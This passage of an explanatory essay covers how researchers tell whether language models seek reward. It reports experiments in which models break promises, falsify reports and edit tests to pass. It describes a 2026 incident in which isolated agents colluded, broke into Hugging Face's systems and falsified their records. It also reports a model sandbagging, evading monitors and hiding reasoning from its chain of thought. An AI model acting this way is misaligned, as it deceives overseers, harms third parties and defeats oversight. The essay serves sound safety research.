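They then studied four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model followed the grader more as training went on. The effect of conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, grew comparatively little. This difference makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents.

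Another experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing a coding task. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs while the leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Δ |
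|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A developer who saw the late checkpoint only when it believed that honesty would be rewarded would have found it more honest than the early one. But the late checkpoint broke its promise in most attempts when it believed that finishing the task would be rewarded. A similar pattern appeared when a model had to decide whether to falsify regulatory reports.

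The experiment also included two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to cheat by changing the files that tested their work. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 and 2 points. The documents never mentioned the cheating, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to change test files.

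These experiments correspond most closely to the faulty tracker. They separate models that follow the grader from models that do what users or developers want. But a model could follow the grader because it wants a high stored reward or because it wants a high score for its own sake. A stricter experiment could use documents stating that the developers discard the grader's scores on certain tasks. A model that wanted the stored reward would then stop trying to get high scores from the grader on those tasks, just as the reward-seeking coach saves its messages during the unrecorded week.

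Højmark and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from one training run, and most of their tasks were short programming problems. A model's behavior might not shift because the model doesn't care about the grader, or because the documents didn't change its beliefs enough. More capable models might also notice an implanted belief and hide how they would otherwise respond to it.

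### When the same act teaches different lessons

Researchers have studied reward tampering in language models since at least 2024, when Denison and colleagues published *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. More recent work suggests an observer can misjudge a model even after seeing every action its training rewarded.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), a study from Anthropic, examined how rewarding hacks affects a model's wider behaviour. Højmark and colleagues summarise the research as showing that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers didn't intend can make it misbehave in other situations too. Inoculation prompting, which gives the model permission to exploit the reward, partly prevents this, though models trained this way can still behave badly in new situations. Counting the hacks in training wouldn't reveal the effect of the permission, because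 the hacks can be the same with or without it.

A model can also learn to hack from training data that contains no hacks. In a 2025 experiment described in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout had a model produce answers under one prompt, then trained it on correct answers with a different prompt attached. The model became more likely to hack, even on tasks drawn from the same source as the training tasks. The researchers read many of the dataset's 146 samples and removed two or three answers, missed by an automatic judge, that had been special-cased to fit the tests.

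The reasoning that came with the answers may explain this. According to figures added to *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, the model mentioned a test case in 50% of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noticed that one of the tests was wrong in 20%. Most of the traces didn't look suspicious. Similarly, every message the coach was rewarded for could have led to a real walk, even though the coach's plan was "get the tracker to 10,000". Training could strengthen that plan along with the useful message.

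In follow-up work, Azarbal and others used the same step to improve behaviour. They generated answers with a prompt that discouraged cheating, then trained the model on those answers with a more permissive prompt attached. They wanted the model to behave well even when the prompt would let it cheat.

### Inferring a motive after the Hugging Face incident

Sometimes an observer has to infer the motive from a bad outcome. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

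The agents might have wanted to steal answers to the test or to find out how the automatic scorer worked. METR judged that they mainly wanted to find out about the scorer. Many of the agents had tasks with no legitimate solution. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the answers the scorer checked for, but they believed it would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not implemented that check, but agents that already had the answers and expected to fail for cheating had more to gain from information about the scorer than from another copy of the answers.

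METR also had AI agents classify the motives of 100 participants who joined during the busiest hour. They found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. At least 86 must therefore have been interested in both, so these counts do little to separate the motives. When the AI agents then chose a primary motive for each participant, they chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. METR noted that the two were often hard to tell apart, and it didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

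Even if METR is right, the agents probably wanted to understand the scorer as a means to something else. An agent that wanted the scoring rule to return a pass would need to know how the rule worked, and so would one that wanted a pass to reach the learning algorithm. The investigation therefore shows what the agents were looking for, but not whether they were reward-seeking or function-pursuing.

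Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't fit a simple desire for reward. Several risked failing their own task to run experiments that might help the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would normally have no reason to do this. However, some of these agents thought they had already disqualified themselves, and one reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." One researcher suggested that the agents cooperated because developers had trained them to work with other agents in certain cases. The investigation did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

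The evidence itself may also be unreliable. The records were so long that METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled METR. The agents had also falsified entries in roughly 7% of their records, although all the cases METR found were small experiments. METR's conclusion is a reasonable reading of a large body of messy evidence, but it is much weaker than a controlled test result.

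### Can we trust what a model writes about its reasons?

METR relied largely on the agents' *chains of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The agents were often frank there, writing that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and they usually went ahead anyway. They tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed little interest in hiding their reasoning, perhaps because they thought the scorer wouldn't read it. This openness gives some reason to believe what they wrote.

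A model can act on a reason without writing it down. In Højmark and colleagues' tests of reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts a model acted to suit the grader without mentioning it in its reasoning. The researchers also found that a model's stated reasoning often doesn't lead clearly to its final action.

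This evidence is less dependable with OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), published with the model, reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately perform badly without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

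OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the system card, OpenAI's longer safety report, as saying that monitorability also fell in the standard evaluations. The card measures monitorability by how much incriminating information the chain of thought contains.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra may misbehave less, but the drop could also be partly due to misbehaviour that is harder for monitors to detect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, partly because models may recognise that someone is evaluating them. It also tracks *verbalised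 metagaming*, in which a model writes about how developers will grade, reward or monitor it. A model that stopped writing about these things would score better on this measure even if it still had the same thoughts.

Future designs may leave less reasoning for people to read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at OpenAI's use of looped transformers, which pass information repeatedly through the same network layers. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

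OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. One option is interpretability, which studies a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues describe work by Anthropic in which a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is stronger evidence than finding the representation, because it shows that the model was using it.

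A coach that cares only about the woman's health might still represent the stored reward somewhere if it understands the phone's software, so using that information doesn't show that it wants the reward. An observer could suppress the representation and repeat the override test. If a coach that had gone silent for a reward of 3 started coaching again, that would be good evidence that it had stopped because of the reward. The observer would still need to know that the intervention had suppressed the right representation and hadn't disturbed anything else.
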